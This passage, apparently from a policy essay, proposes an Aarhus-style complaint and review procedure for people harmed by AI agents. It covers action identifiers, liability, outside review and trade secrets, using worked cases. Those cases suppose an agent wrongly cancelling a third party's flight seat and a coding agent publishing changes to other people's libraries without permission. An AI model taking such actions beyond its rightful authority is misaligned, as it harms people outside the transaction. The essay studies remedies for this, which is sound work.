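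Someone who challenged an approval would also have to show an injury. Metcalf and colleagues point to *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), in which the Supreme Court turned away people who feared government surveillance but couldn't show that it was certain to reach them soon. Oskar would face the same problem, because before the release he can't show that the model will attack his library rather than someone else's. After an attack, a challenge would come too late to prevent the harm.

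None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse, though the sponsors can reintroduce it.

### A complaint procedure modelled on Article 9

Most existing ways for non-users to challenge an AI system's actions are either open to almost everyone but guarantee very little, or provide a real remedy to only a few people. Article 9 of the Aarhus Convention could serve as a model for a better approach. A version for AI would need five parts.

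Each action that could seriously affect someone gets a reference number, or **action identifier**. Shi and DiFranzo would show an affected person only the action that involved her, the authority the agent relied on, the company responsible and how to correct the action. Ben would get the number with his notice, without seeing Anna's messages. For a change to a shared library, the number could appear beside the new version, where any programmer can find it. A model release would also have a number, with a summary of the risk assessment.

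One named company should have to answer each challenge, even if another is partly at fault. If the challenge is to a single action, that company should be the deployer, which chose what the agent could do and is usually best placed to undo the action. It can recover the cost from the developer later. If the challenge is to the release of an AI system, the developer should answer, along with any regulator that approved the release. Without this rule, the travel company, the airline and the maker of the model could send Ben from one to another for weeks.

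The company should review a complaint first, because it can fix obvious mistakes quickly. If it rejects the complaint, someone outside the company should review it. The European Commission's record of never changing a measure after reviewing it internally shows why one stage isn't enough. A review by the same model wouldn't be independent either, because, as Shi and DiFranzo point out, a checker with the same model, context and evidence can share the original agent's blind spots.

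The reviewer must be able to order the company to undo an action, pay compensation for it or stop repeating it. While a complaint is open, the agent shouldn't do anything that makes its action harder to undo, such as spending the refund from Ben's seat.

A complaint should be free at first, and free or inexpensive once it goes to an outside body. Article 9(1) of the Aarhus Convention takes roughly this approach for people whose requests for environmental information are refused. Countries that let them challenge a refusal in court must also offer a quick review that is free or inexpensive, and the final decision binds the authority.

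The EU's Digital Services Act shows that large companies can run something similar. A person can report illegal content to an online platform without an account. If the platform rejects the report, she can complain for free, then take the dispute to a certified outside body for little or no money. But that body can't impose a binding settlement, so the AI version would need to be stronger.

### A wrongly cancelled booking

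Suppose the agent cancels Ben's seat on Sunday morning after wrongly treating the cancellation as minor. It emails him an identifier, and he replies that he paid for the seat himself.

The travel company looks up the identifier and finds his card on the payment record. Anna had no right to give up the seat, so the company restores it that evening. The case takes someone a few minutes and involves no outside reviewer.

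The case is harder if the flight is full by Monday. The company could offer a refund, but Ben needs to travel. An outside reviewer would have to decide before Tuesday, and could order the company to buy him a seat on another flight. A three-month review would be too late, so urgent complaints need to be decided within hours. If nobody can decide in time, Ben should be able to buy a replacement ticket and claim the cost later.

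The passenger might also learn about the cancellation only at the airport. He would then have no identifier, but the company shouldn't be able to reject his complaint for that reason, since his name, flight and date are enough to find the record.

Ben could lose his challenge. If Anna bought his seat and had promised him nothing, the reviewer may decide that she was entitled to take it back, and would then give Ben the reasons for that decision. The reviewer should still check whether the agent ignored his reply, since the company may need to fix that for other passengers.

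### A contested release

Suppose a developer is about to release the coding agent in the table, which can publish new versions of shared code without asking the maintainer. A foundation that supports free software thinks the release will harm people like Oskar. The foundation can challenge it without proving that the agent will damage any particular library, just as an environmental organisation doesn't have to be based near a refinery to challenge it.

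The foundation needs grounds as well as standing. Metcalf and colleagues list three ways in which Americans challenge environmental impact assessments, and each has an AI version:

| Environmental challenge | The foundation's argument |
|---|---|
| The assessment ignored an important effect | The developer considered its customers but not the maintainers of shared code |
| It used inadequate methods | The developer tested whether the model could recognise a stranger's project, but not whether it would leave the project alone |
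| The agency should have chosen a less harmful alternative | The developer could release the agent with publishing switched off until a maintainer approves |

The last argument is probably the strongest, because the condition it supports would protect Oskar and still let the developer release the agent. A reviewer should generally prefer such a condition to a ban.

The reviewer also needs a law to apply. If the law requires developers to assess risks to third parties, the reviewer can decide whether this developer did so. If no such law exists, the foundation is asking the reviewer to make policy, and it should take its case to the legislature instead. EU law falls between these two cases. It places duties on developers of general-purpose models, but they don't need an authority's approval before releasing a model, so there is no permit to challenge.

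When a challenge needs to be heard depends on how the model is released. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, so a reviewer could hear the case after release and pause one feature if necessary. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so the foundation would need to see the risk assessment, and be able to ask for a delay, before the developer publishes the files.

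A complaint shouldn't delay a release automatically, or a competitor could hold up a rival's product by sending one. The reviewer should ask how likely the harm is, whether it is reversible, and what problems the delay would cause. Some new versions fix dangerous flaws in old ones, so waiting can also harm people.

### Too many complaints

If one in 10,000 of a popular agent service's five million daily actions led to a complaint, the company would receive 500 complaints a day. Suppose it could settle 400 of them immediately by restoring whatever the agent changed, and the other 100 took half an hour each. Those 100 would require 50 hours of work a day, or about six full-time staff, far fewer than the 10,000 people needed to consider every action in advance.

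A careless company's figures could be much worse. That would be a good reason to change the agent, and the company would have an incentive to do so because it pays for the reviews.

AI also makes complaining easier. An agent could send 100,000 objections overnight, many of them false. Identifiers help with complaints about single actions, because the company can reject complaints that cite an invented number and combine those that cite the same one. The Digital Services Act also lets platforms, after a warning, temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently send plainly unfounded ones. But companies shouldn't reject a complaint just because AI wrote it, since Ben may need that help if he writes badly or speaks a different language from the company.

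Identifiers do less to protect challenges to a release, because anyone can copy the release number. The reviewer can group identical arguments and answer each one once, and the number of copies should not change the answer.

### Trade secrets and security

Metcalf and colleagues describe trade secrets as a barrier for people who want to hold developers to account. The Aarhus Convention usefully limits this kind of secrecy. An authority may withhold a company's commercial information if the law protects its confidentiality, but must disclose information about emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment. For example, it could withhold details of a refinery's process but would have to disclose relevant information about what the refinery emits.

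The same distinction works quite well for AI agents. The developer can keep its training methods secret, but what its agent did to Ben's booking is more like an emission, so Ben should be able to see it.

Some complaints depend on information that a company considers secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the assessment had used her data. If the credit company believed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the authority or court, which would decide how much she could see. A reviewer of AI complaints could likewise examine the information and decide how much to disclose to the person complaining.

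Disclosing security information requires more caution, because a detailed account of how a model's safeguards fail could help someone get round them. A vetted reviewer could read the full risk assessment while the foundation gets a summary. But the foundation can't correct a mistake it isn't allowed to see. Letting a vetted expert argue the foundation's side in private would partly solve this.

People may also use tracing to find someone who doesn't want to be found. For example, if a woman uses an agent to cancel a trip with her violent partner, he might report the agent as harmful in order to learn which account she uses. Chocron and colleagues propose accepting tracing requests only from authorised bodies, recording each request and having someone review each match before anyone acts on it. The company should also be able to deal with most complaints without telling the complainant which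 customer gave the instruction, for example by restoring a cancelled seat or paying for a new one.
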